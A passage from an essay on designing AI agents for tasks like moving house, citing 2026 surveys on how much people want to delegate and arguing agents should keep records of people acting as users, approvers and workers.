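A person may want to do a step herself even if an agent or a mover would do it better. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (November 2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues asked 289 American adults how much of various tasks they would give to an AI system that could do them completely, with answers from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

| Area of life | Average answer |
|---|---|
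| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

Respondents wanted to hand over the whole task in only 15% of answers, and nothing in 16%. People who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted less of it, even after Wheeler and colleagues accounted for trust in the AI. On average, respondents trusted human workers and human-AI teams about equally, and both more than an AI agent alone.

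Many people apparently want to take part in a task more than they want to supervise it, which the approver model doesn't allow for. Participants asked for help or collaboration in 66% of their written answers, for the agent to do the task itself in 48%, and explicitly for control in only 8.8%. (An answer could count towards more than one of these.) Still, they often wanted the agent to do the work and leave the important decisions to them. One who asked for control wanted it to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes".

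The participants were relatively enthusiastic about AI and answered as users, and those who wanted no automation did not get the written question. Nobody seems to have asked packers or cleaners which parts of their jobs they would want to keep, and the study can't show this.

People also differ in how much they want an agent to do. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) watched students do 16 small tasks on a website with an AI assistant. About half of the variation in how much they used the assistant came from differences between the students. They did not systematically avoid it for risky operations such as deleting a record, though the records weren't their own. Because of these differences between people, an agent should ask a new tenant what she wants to do herself instead of assuming she wants the same as the last tenant.

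For the cost rule, this means the cheapest worker isn't always the right one. A hired packer could wrap a box of family letters in five minutes, but if the tenant would like to spend an hour rereading them first, the agent shouldn't try to save her that time. It only has to make sure she starts early enough.

### One person in several roles

The tenant with the letters is a user because she wants to keep that task, and an approver because she agrees the budget. She is also a worker, since the van can't leave until she has finished it.

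An agent that treats her only as a user can fail to schedule the work she does herself. She tells it that she will pack the letters and the kitchen. It stores this as a preference, takes the kitchen off the packer's list and plans no time for it, because it doesn't record durations for preferences. She gets home from work at 19:00 on Thursday with four hours of packing to do and gives up at 22:00. When the crew arrives on Friday, the kitchen is only three quarters packed. With a worker record, the agent would have asked when she was free and how long she needed. It could then have offered her Wednesday evening too, or a packer for the last hour.

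One person can hold several roles without making planning harder, as long as the agent keeps the roles separate. But holding several roles can bias checking, because the person may gain from one result. A tenant who checks a cleaner's work saves money by rejecting it. A packer who checks her own boxes gains by approving them, so someone else should check them.

The worker model should therefore add to the user and approver models, not replace them. A record about a packer doesn't show what the tenant wants, and a packer can't authorise spending the tenant's money. EpochX concludes that designers should recognise intermediate workers, which is right as an addition to the other two models. The case for it rests mainly on what a schedule needs to work, because no published experiment seems to have compared an agent that keeps records about workers with one that doesn't.

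An agent that stores people's locations and signs of fatigue can also be used to watch them, so it should hold only what the plan needs. For example, it can schedule a packer using "available from 8:40, needs a break at 10:30, leaves at 14:00" without tracking her phone.

A designer can also decide for each step whether to keep a worker record. If the agent needs only a fact or a permission, asking is enough. If a step takes a lot of someone's time and other steps have to wait for it, the agent should record when she can do it, how long she expects it to take, what she will be paid and whether she has agreed. The same applies to the tenant's own packing, except that there is no pay to record.
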